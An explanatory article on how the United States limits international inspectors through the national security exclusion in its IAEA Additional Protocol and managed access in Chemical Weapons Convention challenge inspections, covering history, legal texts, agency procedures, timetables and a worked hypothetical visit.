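# National security exclusions and managed access in US verification commitments

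## What are national security exclusions and managed access?

National security exclusions and managed access are two ways for a country to accept international inspection while keeping its secrets. An exclusion exempts a place, an activity or a body of information from an agreement. Managed access lets inspectors in under restrictions. The United States relies on both, chiefly in its nuclear agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). An agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would raise the same choice, and American companies and agencies would be among the main targets of inspection.

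An IAEA inspector might visit a large American laboratory where one building holds unclassified research on reactor fuel and the next holds work on warheads. The inspector asks to see the fuel research and wipe a few surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The host could reply that the agreement does not cover the site, or refuse access whatever the agreement provides. It could also offer managed access, for example by covering some equipment, switching off the screens and escorting the inspector to an agreed room. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's article-by-article analysis for the Senate, describes almost exactly this kind of mixed site and treats it as a case for managed access, provided that the restrictions could protect classified information.

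### The treaties and their inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Most of its inspections are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty requires its members to accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, except for the five it defines as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

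Any access the United States grants the IAEA is therefore voluntary. The current US arrangement includes an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and the right to visit more places. The IAEA drew up the model for these protocols after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had built undeclared nuclear facilities. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009.

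The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. It gives no member special status, so the United States is under the same ban as the rest. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects members' reports and sends inspectors to check them. Members can take grave cases to the UN Security Council or General Assembly, as the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), explains.

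### The vocabulary of inspection

*Verification* is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example by comparing a reactor's fuel records with the fuel in its storage pond. It usually begins with a *declaration*, a state's formal report of its relevant sites, materials or activities. The United States, for example, must update its declaration to the IAEA by 15 May each year, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a fact sheet from the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex. The declaration includes uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of fuel-cycle equipment, and private companies supply much of the information.

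A *routine inspection* checks a declaration at a site that the state has listed. DESNZ, the British energy ministry, tells plants that handle certain chemicals that most declared industrial facilities are eligible for an OPCW visit. A *challenge inspection* starts from a suspicion. Any CWC member may ask the OPCW to send a team at short notice to a place in another member state, even a warehouse that appears in no declaration. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, calls this right to request an inspection a key element of the convention's verification.

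The Additional Protocol also provides for visits called *complementary access*. The IAEA chooses the place, without needing an accusation from another state, and normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. It can use these visits to follow up a question about a declaration or to check that a nuclear site holds no undeclared material. It is not allowed to work through the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access is a spot check and falls well short of an audit.

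A *limit on access* is any rule that restricts what inspectors may visit, see, measure or take away. A *national security exclusion* is the broadest limit that a treaty can contain. In 2002, the State Department announced that the United States would use its exclusion to stop the IAEA from taking environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites. *Managed access* is a narrower limit, such as covering a sensitive machine while inspectors examine the rest of the room. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host to remove papers from offices, shroud displays and equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

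American and IAEA negotiators agreed on a very similar list for the Additional Protocol, in places word for word the same, although the two lists come from different treaties and protect different secrets. The negotiators left out one item, under which inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random.

A *refusal right* is a power in a state's own law to deny an inspection, whether or not the treaty allows the denial. The U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives the President this right for chemical inspections.

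A *self-judging clause* lets the state that invokes it decide whether its conditions are met. The American nuclear exclusion is one, since it applies wherever "the United States decides" that IAEA access would touch activities of direct national security significance. The State Department reads this as "sole discretion". Under the chemical treaty, a host may take the measures "necessary to protect national security", but may not use that right to conceal a violation. Another party could argue that a given measure was unnecessary or concealed a violation, while the nuclear clause provides much less basis for a challenge.

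### Assurance and disclosure

Each additional thing an inspector observes makes a hidden violation less likely. All of these limits exist because the same observation may also reveal something the host has good reason to protect, such as the design of a warhead part, an intelligence service's methods or a step in a company's manufacturing process.

Entering more buildings gives inspectors a better chance of finding a violation, but it also exposes more unrelated work. Suppose a site has twenty similar buildings and one of them hides forbidden work. Inspectors who enter five buildings at random have a 25 percent chance of finding it, and those who enter ten have a 50 percent chance. To be certain of finding it, they must enter all twenty, including the nineteen that hold no forbidden work. Larger violations are easier to catch. If the forbidden work fills three buildings, five random visits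 have about a 60 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

Much of the skill in managed access lies in gaining more assurance with less disclosure. In chemical sampling, for example, a full analysis of a wipe from a factory wall could reveal a good deal about what the factory makes and how. Under the CWC, the host may restrict the analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. Inspectors learn whether a listed agent was there without learning the company's recipe, but the test would miss a new agent that is not yet on the lists.

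Inspections can also fail because inspectors have too little access. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) traces the push for stronger nuclear inspections to two failures. Iraq built facilities that it never declared, and North Korea diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and hid the activity while inspectors were present. The older rules confined the IAEA to certain areas within declared facilities. Some of Iraq's secret work took place near buildings that the agency was already inspecting.

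How much a limit on inspectors' access reduces assurance depends on what they are trying to find out. For the IAEA in the United States, the reduction is small. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) notes that the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and so there is "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here." The visits serve mainly to show other countries that Washington accepts what it asks of them, and to help the agency develop techniques for use elsewhere. Limits reduce assurance more in a challenge inspection under the CWC, because the United States is prohibited from having chemical weapons and a room that inspectors cannot enter might contain them.

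### Government secrets and company secrets

The law treats a warhead component and a patented valve differently, even though a host may want to hide both by covering them with a sheet.

Article 1 of the US Additional Protocol protects government secrets through the national security exclusion and a right to managed access for activities of direct national security significance. Countries without nuclear weapons have no equivalent in their own protocols. Company secrets come under Article 7, which is available to every state with a protocol. If a state requests it, the IAEA must agree to managed access that protects commercially sensitive information, prevents the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, or meets safety and physical protection rules. Article 7 contains no exclusion, so an American enrichment company worried about its centrifuge design has much the same protection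 as a Japanese one, unless the US government decides that the design also matters to national security.

Domestic law widens the gap between the protection of government secrets and that of company secrets. Congress prohibited the disclosure of government secrets. Nothing in the statute that implements the Additional Protocol, as printed in the U.S. Code, permits anyone to give the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category that includes nuclear weapons design. For company secrets, Congress added remedies after disclosure. Money can partly make up for the loss of a trade secret, but hardly for the loss of a weapons design. The chemical weapons statute, also in the U.S. Code, defines confidential business information to include any chemical structure, plant design process or operating method. A company that loses such information through an inspection can sue the United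 States for compensation, and if it makes an initial case, the government has to disprove it.

When the IAEA visits a civilian plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials from the commission and other agencies go along to help protect both classified and proprietary information, as the NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains to plant operators. The IAEA must also keep a strict regime for protecting the confidential information it receives, and the CWC has an annex on confidentiality that sets duties for its own inspectorate.

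### Where a limit can be written

A limit is most secure when it is written into the treaty itself. The American exclusion is in Article 1.b of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the day before signature. The rules on managed access in challenge inspections are in an annex to the CWC, and the annexes bind members exactly as the articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A state that uses such a limit is exercising a right that the other side granted. The State Department could therefore tell the Senate that the United States would keep some nuclear material and activities undeclared, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

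The Senate can add limits when it consents to a treaty, which takes two-thirds of the senators present. The resolution that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended for the Additional Protocol had two conditions, "binding upon the President", and eight understandings. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that regulations on the exclusion and vulnerability assessments of sensitive sites would be complete within 180 days. One understanding gave Congress 60 days to block the addition of a location to the declared list on national security grounds. Terms like these govern American officials and do not change the IAEA's formal rights, but they can limit what those officials offer its inspectors in practice.

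Congress can also limit inspections by ordinary statute. It has done so for both agreements, but only the chemical weapons statute goes further than the treaty. In the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the Additional Protocol, from a 2006 law, Congress declared that the United States would allow no inspection of places of direct national security significance. It cited Article 1.b, a limit that the IAEA had already accepted. The chemical weapons statute of 1998 lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The CWC contains no such power. Under the convention, a host "shall provide access" within the area that the challenging state has named. The host may manage that access, but if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer *alternative means*, meaning other evidence that would settle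 the concern. A President who refused a challenge team all access would be acting within American law but, on the convention's plain wording, would probably be breaching it.

It therefore matters whether the other parties agreed to a limit. If they did, they could weigh it before signing and bargain for something in return, as the CWC's members did with alternative means. When one country adds a limit afterwards, the others have no such chance to bargain. They must guess how widely it will be used, and each of them can pass a similar law. For this reason, the table's chemical column separates what the treaty allows from what only the American statute allows.

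| | US Additional Protocol | CWC challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The IAEA | The OPCW, with no inspectors from the United States or the challenging state |
| What triggers a visit | The IAEA's own request for complementary access, normally with at least 24 hours' notice | Another member's request over a suspected violation, with at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry |
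| What the United States may withhold | Any activity, place or information that it decides is of direct national security significance; it may also manage access to protect government or company secrets | Under the treaty: sensitive areas, equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, with a duty to try to offer alternative means. Under US statute only: a whole facility, if the President determines that inspection may threaten national security |

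## How does the exclusion in the US Additional Protocol work?

The exclusion dates from 1967, three decades before the protocol, when governments were negotiating the NPT. Japan and the European Community countries without nuclear weapons opposed a rule that would send inspectors only to countries like theirs, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would raise their nuclear industries' costs and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. President Lyndon Johnson answered that the United States would accept the inspections it asked of others, except where they involved its nuclear weapons programmes.

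His pledge became the Voluntary Offer, which the United States and the IAEA signed in Vienna on 18 November 1977. The agreement came into force on 9 December 1980 and still applies alongside the protocol. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. It can therefore keep a facility closed by leaving it off the list, and it left off every Defense Department site, according to the 2004 report of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

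The Voluntary Offer covers only facilities with nuclear material, but the Additional Protocol also covers equipment makers, uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008) explained to American companies. Because the protocol also allows complementary access, leaving sites off a list would no longer be enough to protect every secret.

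During the negotiations on the model protocol, the United States said that it would accept the same terms with an exclusion for national security. The United States and the IAEA signed the American version on 12 June 1998, and President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate on 9 May 2002. The Senate gave its consent on 31 March 2004, the implementing act became law on 18 December 2006, and the protocol came into force on 6 January 2009. According to the IAEA, the other four nuclear-weapon states already had protocols by then, though American officials told the Senate that none of the four had accepted the full model text.

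### The three clauses

In Article 1.b, the United States agrees to apply the protocol, "excluding only instances" where this would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places or information connected with them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*). Because the clause covers "instances" of access rather than whole facilities, the United States can leave a building off its declaration, close a declared building to inspectors for a week, or block one sampling method while allowing the others.

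The clause does not define "direct national security significance" or specify who decides what has it. The phrases "the United States decides" and "sole discretion" come from the State Department's description of the clause in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

Before ratifying the protocol, the United States told the IAEA how it interpreted the exclusion. On 30 April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the agency, wrote to its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that use of the exclusion was a "unilateral prerogative", which no other party could interpret or ask the United States to justify. The United States had not asked for a reply and received none. Staff of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations raised the letter with IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna and found no sign of a negative reaction.

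The exclusion is therefore self-judging under an interpretation that the United States announced in its letter and the IAEA did not dispute. Explicit wording in the article would have been stronger, but an IAEA official who wanted to contest a refusal would first have to explain why the agency did not object to the letter. Congress has also tied American officials to the letter through the findings in *22 USC 8101*, which commit the United States to carrying out the protocol on the letter's principles.

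Article 1.c gives the United States the right to use managed access for the same activities, places and information. The clause applies "without prejudice" to the exclusion, so an American host who offers a managed visit can still refuse access.

Under Article 7, which protects company secrets, the host instead requests managed access and the two sides arrange it together. Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, told senators that managed access under Article 1 was "more robust".

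If a company that makes centrifuges for enriching uranium wants to hide a rotor design from competitors, the government can ask for managed access under Article 7. If one corner of the workshop also holds classified work, the government can set restrictions under Article 1.c to protect it. If officials conclude that no combination of covers and escorts would be enough, they can use Article 1.b to keep the inspectors out.

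A Subsidiary Arrangement, a technical agreement that the two sides signed on the same day as the protocol, lists six measures for managed access under Article 1:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment
- covering particular sensitive items, such as computers or electronic systems
- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data
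- restricting the IAEA's instruments or environmental samples to the purpose of the visit
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of a location

American hosts may use measures beyond these six. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, told the President that the arrangement specified only some of the measures the United States intended to use, and the Senate committee recommended an understanding to the same effect.

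### Who decides

*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* assigns the decision to use the exclusion "solely" to the affected department or agency. The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019), a public instruction to the department's staff, names six lead agencies: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and four departments (State, Commerce, Defense and Energy). Any of the six may exclude a place in which it has a national security interest. It does not need the others' agreement beforehand, but they can take a disagreement to an interagency process.

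Agencies apply the exclusion using a set of principles dated 24 February 1998, which the Department of Defense (2008) cites in the previous edition of the instruction. The Senate committee saw these principles in a classified study.

The Defense Department's public reading of the exclusion is very broad. Its definition of an activity of direct national security significance covers any current or former department activity related to military, national security or homeland defence capability, including training, supply, infrastructure and personnel. The associated information need not be classified. The department declares none of its own activities under the protocol, and it can exclude a civilian facility if its location next to a military site might let inspectors see too much.

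Under the same instruction, if a reviewer lacks essential information about a facility, the department excludes the facility until the information arrives. This default fits poorly with Brooks's assurance to senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption", since a civilian laboratory could be left out of the declaration because of a badly completed form. Officials also risk more by excluding too little, which might expose a weapons programme, than by excluding too much, since the IAEA has no list of what is missing and so will not complain.

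The Department of Defense tells its staff that, once a visit is under way, they should use managed access as far as possible and turn to the exclusion only where managed access would fail. The exclusion does not apply outside the United States, so for US government property abroad the department has to rely on its agreements with the host country.

### From the declaration to the sample

Most exclusions happen before any inspector asks to visit. American companies send their annual reports to the Commerce Department by 31 January. Officials in several agencies then check the proposed entries, and the Department of Defense gives its own branches 60 days to name any that should be removed. Congress sees the resulting declaration before it goes to the IAEA in May.

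According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States declares an activity only if it is unclassified and the US has already decided that it can give the IAEA enough access, managed if necessary, to check the entry. An ordinary member of the NPT, by contrast, declares its activities and then has to let inspectors in. The United States can also leave out parts of its civilian nuclear programme if it decides that it cannot give enough access to them.

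The exclusion makes the US declaration checkable but deliberately incomplete. The administration told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that inspections in a nuclear-weapon state were never meant to test whether the declaration was complete. According to Brill's letter, the IAEA should therefore judge any gap or inconsistency only against what the United States has reported about civil nuclear activities. Suppose satellite photographs show a large new building at a US nuclear site that does not appear in the declaration. In Japan, such a discovery would be grounds for a question and perhaps a visit, but on Washington's reading, the US building may be something the IAEA has agreed the United States need not declare.

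Leaving a place out of the declaration also removes most of the IAEA's rights to go there, because most of those rights apply only to declared places. Inspectors may selectively visit a declared mine, or anywhere on what the protocol calls a *site*, to check for undeclared activity. The NRC explains that only a facility that has sent the IAEA its design information counts as a site, and the United States draws the site's boundary. Inspectors may visit a research laboratory or equipment factory outside such a site only if they have an unresolved question about the declaration. If the United States cannot admit them there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

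Article 5.c is one way for the IAEA to seek access to places that the United States never declared. It allows the agency to name any location where it wants to take environmental samples, such as wipes from a wall. The State Department told the Senate that it would use the exclusion to refuse any visit that would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance.

The exclusion can rule out a particular method even inside a declared building. For example, the United States bans location-specific environmental sampling at weapons production sites. It is harder to control what a sample reveals than what an inspector sees. A sheet can hide a machine, but it doesn't remove dust that settled on the floor years ago, which may be why the ban also covers former sites.

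The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve wide-area sampling, which collects traces across a region instead of at one location, before inspectors can use it anywhere. The Board had not done so by 2004. In his letter, Brill foresaw no circumstances in which the IAEA would need it in the United States, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations doubted whether American agencies could ever be certain that it would reveal no sensitive information.

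### The Senate's conditions and the statute

The Senate committee approved the protocol 19–0 on 4 March 2004, but attached conditions because it was unsure that the agencies would be ready to protect their secrets in time. Under the first condition, the President had to certify that regulations on the exclusion would follow the classified principles, that the agencies would have rules for managed access, and that staff at sensitive declared locations would receive security and counterintelligence training. The second dealt with vulnerability assessments, studies of what an inspector could learn at a particular site. The Defense and Energy Departments had carried out ten in 1999 and 2000, but the administration admitted that the assumptions behind them were no longer valid.

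The committee allowed 180 days for the regulations because the protocol gives the United States the same period to submit its first declaration. The rules would therefore be in force by the time the IAEA had a list of places to ask about.

Several of the eight understandings repeat protections from the Voluntary Offer or the CWC. One requires the President to tell Congress within 30 days if he finds persuasive information that an IAEA employee wilfully leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss. The committee nonetheless called the agency's record with American confidential information "consistently positive". Committee staff had visited the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and seen how the agency tries to keep analysts from knowing where a sample came from.

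The 2006 act turned much of this into permanent law. Under the U.S. Code, complementary access requires authorisation from the US government, and American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. The protocol allows escorts only if they do not delay or impede the inspectors, and the act limits the number of escorts to the minimum necessary. At private premises, the act excludes staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the two federal agencies for workplace and mine safety, so a company that admits the IAEA does not also admit these domestic regulators.

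Inspectors and officials must show their credentials to the owner or manager before they enter. The act also provides for warrants, and under *22 USC 8122* a warrant's terms can change what the visit may cover.

Under the U.S. Code, inspectors cannot be nationals of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of international terrorism. The protocol separately gives the United States three months to reject an inspector whom the IAEA's Board has approved.

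The statute also requires the President to assess the vulnerability of all places open to inspection at least every five years. He must give Congress 60 days' notice before adding a place to the declaration or removing one, explain the change, and certify that each agency with a national security interest has examined the places on the list. The Senate committee had decided against such a notice period in 2004 because it feared that the annual declaration would not be ready in time. The reports to Congress cover the places that the President intends to declare or remove, so they need not include a facility that agencies excluded from the start.

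Each agency also has its own procedures. For Energy Department sites, the *Manual for Implementation of the Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol* (Veal, 2008) gave detailed instructions covering both agreements and the common procedures that the agencies follow. The department approved Manual 142.2-1 on 4 September 2008, four months before the protocol came into force, and certified it in December 2014.

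Brooks had already told the Senate that, where national security was at stake, the department's sites would offer managed access only if a security evaluation showed that it reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Otherwise the department would use the exclusion. He put the cost of preparation at about $220,000 per site.

### A request with 24 hours' notice

Suppose the Energy Department owns a laboratory where researchers in one building do unclassified work on reactor fuel without using nuclear material. The building next door makes components for a Defense Department weapon. The IAEA has read a scientific paper from the fuel group that mentions a furnace missing from the US declaration.

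The most important decision came much earlier, when officials reviewed the laboratory's proposed entry. The Energy and Defense Departments both concluded that inspectors could see the fuel building without learning about the weapons work, so the United States declared it. If either department had disagreed, or if the Defense Department had lacked the information to judge, the United States would have left the building out, and the IAEA would have had no entry to compare with the paper.

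The furnace raises a question about a declared activity, and the United States expects a chance to answer before the IAEA asks for a visit. The United States could reply that the furnace arrived after the reporting date. If the IAEA is not satisfied, it sends a written request at 9 a.m. on Tuesday to visit at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, stating its reasons and planned activities.

The Energy Department hosts the visit because it owns the laboratory. Its staff check the request and ask the Defense Department whether anything has changed since the declaration. A delivery of weapon components is now due to cross the shared yard on Wednesday morning. The Defense Department could exclude the yard for those hours, or even the whole building. But moving the delivery to the afternoon would protect the components just as well and allow the visit to go ahead.

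The host team, the American officials who will accompany the inspectors, spends the rest of Tuesday planning the visit. It chooses an entrance that does not face the weapons building. Laboratory staff remove papers from two offices, cover another project's test rig and log off the computers. They leave the furnace uncovered because the inspectors are coming to see it.

The inspectors would also like to take wipe samples from the surfaces around the furnace. If the laboratory has ever belonged to the weapons production complex, the United States will refuse, even though the fuel building has only held civilian research. Otherwise, the hosts can agree to the samples and restrict the analysis to the question about the furnace. In either case, the hosts can offer purchase records and a demonstration.

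On Wednesday an inspector notices a storeroom behind the furnace and asks to see inside. A second door in the room leads to the weapons building. The Energy Department's representative is willing to lock that door and let one inspector in. The Defense Department's representative is not convinced this is safe.

Under the Department of Defense instruction, he should first look for another way to meet the IAEA's need, such as by photographing the shelves. If that fails, he withholds consent, asks for an exclusion and passes the dispute to more senior officials. If they cannot settle it within the time the protocol allows, the instruction requires the department's team members to apply the exclusion and keep the storeroom shut until the dispute is settled.

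The legal basis for keeping the room shut affects the United States' remaining obligations to the IAEA. If the hosts rely on managed access, they must still make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means. According to the State Department, the exclusion exempts the United States from that requirement. The hosts may still give the inspectors the photographs, but only as a courtesy. The inspectors have no right to be told why the room is closed, and nothing they have seen would let them tell whether it holds weapon parts or a second furnace.

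### The inspection record

The IAEA has made little use of its access to US facilities. By 2004 the Voluntary Offer list held roughly 245 facilities, and inspectors had visited 19 of them since 1981, according to the Congressional Budget Office's analysis for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The 19 were six civilian power or research reactors, six fuel fabrication plants, six Energy Department facilities and one other. From 1993 onwards, inspectors came only at the US government's request, to monitor nuclear material it no longer needed for weapons.

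The numbers had fallen further by June 2012, the date of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Safeguards*. About 265 facilities under the commission's licensing system were then eligible for inspection. The IAEA had selected four, which reported their nuclear material to the agency, but it was inspecting none of them. The only American facility it was inspecting was the Energy Department's K Area Material Storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. Neither count includes complementary access visits or the activities that the United States has declared under the protocol. Before ratification, the administration had told the Senate committee that an inspection under the protocol was very unlikely.

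The exclusion explains only part of this record, because the IAEA did not inspect hundreds of the facilities on the list. The agency had about 230 inspectors worldwide in 2004, and the administration did not expect it to "waste scarce resources" on a nuclear-weapon state. American hosts have therefore had few occasions to refuse inspectors who pressed for more access.

Protecting secrets from these rare visits is still expensive. The Congressional Budget Office expected the IAEA's additional inspections in the United States to cost about $240,000 a year. It expected American agencies to spend $20 million to $30 million setting up the system and then $10 million to $15 million a year, mostly to protect national security and company secrets.

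## How does managed access work in a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

A country could use an exclusion like the American nuclear one to hide weapons the CWC forbids, so the negotiators needed a rule that would protect secrets without putting any building off limits to inspectors. They settled on managed access after the United States proposed a much more intrusive rule and then changed its mind.

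### From open invitation to managed access

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty (CD/500) to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where governments were negotiating the chemical weapons ban. In his speech, printed in the Conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush explained why chemical weapons were so hard to inspect. Chemical shells look almost the same as ordinary ones, and it is difficult to tell a plant that makes them from one that makes industrial chemicals. Inspectors could watch a country destroy the stocks and factories it had declared, but they also had to know that it had declared everything, and Bush called hidden sites "our most formidable challenge".

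Bush's solution was an "open invitation". Every party would open all its military sites, and any other facility its government owned or controlled, to international inspection at short notice. He acknowledged that this openness "would come at a price" for every state, including his own, and said that the United States was willing to accept that.

The proposal shocked other governments. Countries then monitored arms control agreements with satellites and other intelligence, as the arms control analyst Amy Smithson points out in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 review of the convention's first two years. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet exchanged even routine inspections. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Moscow immediately dismissed the draft, but negotiators later used it as the basis for their talks.

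The American position soon became known by the slogan "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", and Smithson describes CD/500 in nearly the same words. According to a U.S. Army article from the early 1990s, the slogan went well beyond what Washington had meant, and the United States had "consistently opposed" an overly intrusive system. The objection to "anywhere" is fair, since Bush's offer covered government sites but not private factories outside government control. The claim of consistent opposition is harder to accept, because in 1984 Bush had offered to open every American military site and had accepted the resulting loss of secrecy.

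By 1991 Washington wanted better protection from challenge inspections, because any party could have asked under CD/500 to inspect an American weapons laboratory or a secret aircraft programme. The Army article lists the government's concerns as national security, company secrets, legal problems and conflicts with other treaties. On 15 July 1991 the United States made new proposals for challenge inspections, which Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The Army article calls the new position "managed access" and says it allowed up to six and a half days of negotiation.

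Britain had already tabled a paper in June 1989 on trial inspections at its own military sites (Hansard 1989). By July 1991, the government was also describing inspections more cautiously. When a member of Parliament asked that month whether it still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal", the minister Douglas Hogg replied only that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be an essential part of the system.

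The other governments still had to agree. On 11 October 1991 the chairman of the negotiating committee issued a four-page text, the UN's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for further drafting. Negotiators concluded the convention on 3 September 1992, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

American critics of the treaty used the change as an argument against it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief subtitled "A Bad Deal for America", counts it as one of two concessions that sped up the talks, along with President Bush's promise to give up chemical retaliation. The new terms may well have made agreement easier, but they were only partly a concession, because they also gave the United States protection it wanted.

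### The timetable

Article IX of the convention creates the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure. The times below come from Part X as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, except the Executive Council's 12-hour limit, which is in Article IX. "Arrival" means the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an international airport.

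| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| The Executive Council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
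| The team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 hours if the facility is declared |
| Talks on the boundary end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team gets access inside the requested boundary | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the host agrees to an extension |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to its base |
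| The host sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

A government that suspects a violation can start by asking the other state for an explanation, which that state must give within 10 days. This step is optional, and it may give a violator time to remove the evidence. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that 28 officials and specialists discussed this concern, among others, at a workshop in Washington.

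The request for a challenge inspection goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states. It must name the country, the point of entry, the type and size of the site and the treaty provisions in doubt, and include the information behind the suspicion. The convention requires only a "concern" and sets no standard of evidence. The accuser can leave out the exact location and send it later, which makes it harder for the host to prepare, but the host must still get 12 hours' notice.

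The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Even a host with many allies on the Council would struggle to get that many votes. Neither the host nor the requesting state can take part in the decision, and because the threshold counts every member, an absence has the same effect as a vote to go ahead. If the Council does not meet within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead.

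After the team lands, the two sides settle the boundary of the area that it will inspect. The accuser's proposed line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. According to Tucker, a host might enlarge the area to keep inspectors farther from a sensitive building while they wait. A cheating host might want more ground in which to hide things. If the talks fail, the host's line becomes the final boundary, but the host must still give access within the area that the accuser originally named.

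The 108-hour limit is the sum of the 36 hours allowed for reaching the site and the 72 hours for discussing the boundary. With the initial 12 hours' notice, a host can have five days between learning the location and giving inspectors access. It may need some of this time to find out who owns the site, obtain a map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right in 2002, but others at the workshop disputed this. The treaty's wording supports the critics, since the host must provide access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours at most. At declared chemical plants and weapons sites, the team gets access after a briefing and a discussion of its plan, which together take at most three hours. Undeclared sites, where the accuser is most likely to suspect a hidden stockpile, therefore have the longest waits.

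The host could use this long wait to drive the weapons away, so it must record departing vehicles from 12 hours after the team's arrival. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can log, photograph and film the traffic and look inside departing vehicles under managed access. They can also take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could drive away with incriminating papers, although moving hundreds of shells this way would be difficult.

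Before the inspectors enter, the host gives them a safety briefing and a map of all the structures on the site, and may point out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The team then writes an initial plan, which it can revise as it learns more. The team has 84 hours for the inspection, including nights. Members might each spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight writing and analysing, and eight resting.

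The country that requested the inspection may send an observer, who can make recommendations to the inspection team but sees only what the host country allows. The host can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must mention the refusal.

The report covers the facts the team found and how much access and cooperation it received. The host can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential information. Every member state receives the final report, and the Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

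### What the host may restrict

Paragraph 48 of Part X gives the host the right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Most of the measures it lists also appear in the arrangement for the US Additional Protocol: removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, restricting sample analysis and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into parts of the site. The CWC's list also includes random choice, in which inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings to inspect, or of the rooms and contents of a sensitive building. The host can propose other measures. How much each measure hinders the inspectors depends on the accusation. Inspectors looking for shells in a warehouse can do without the papers on a manager's desk, but if they suspect that a factory has diverted industrial chemicals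 to make nerve agent, they may need its purchase orders and production records more than a view of its machinery.

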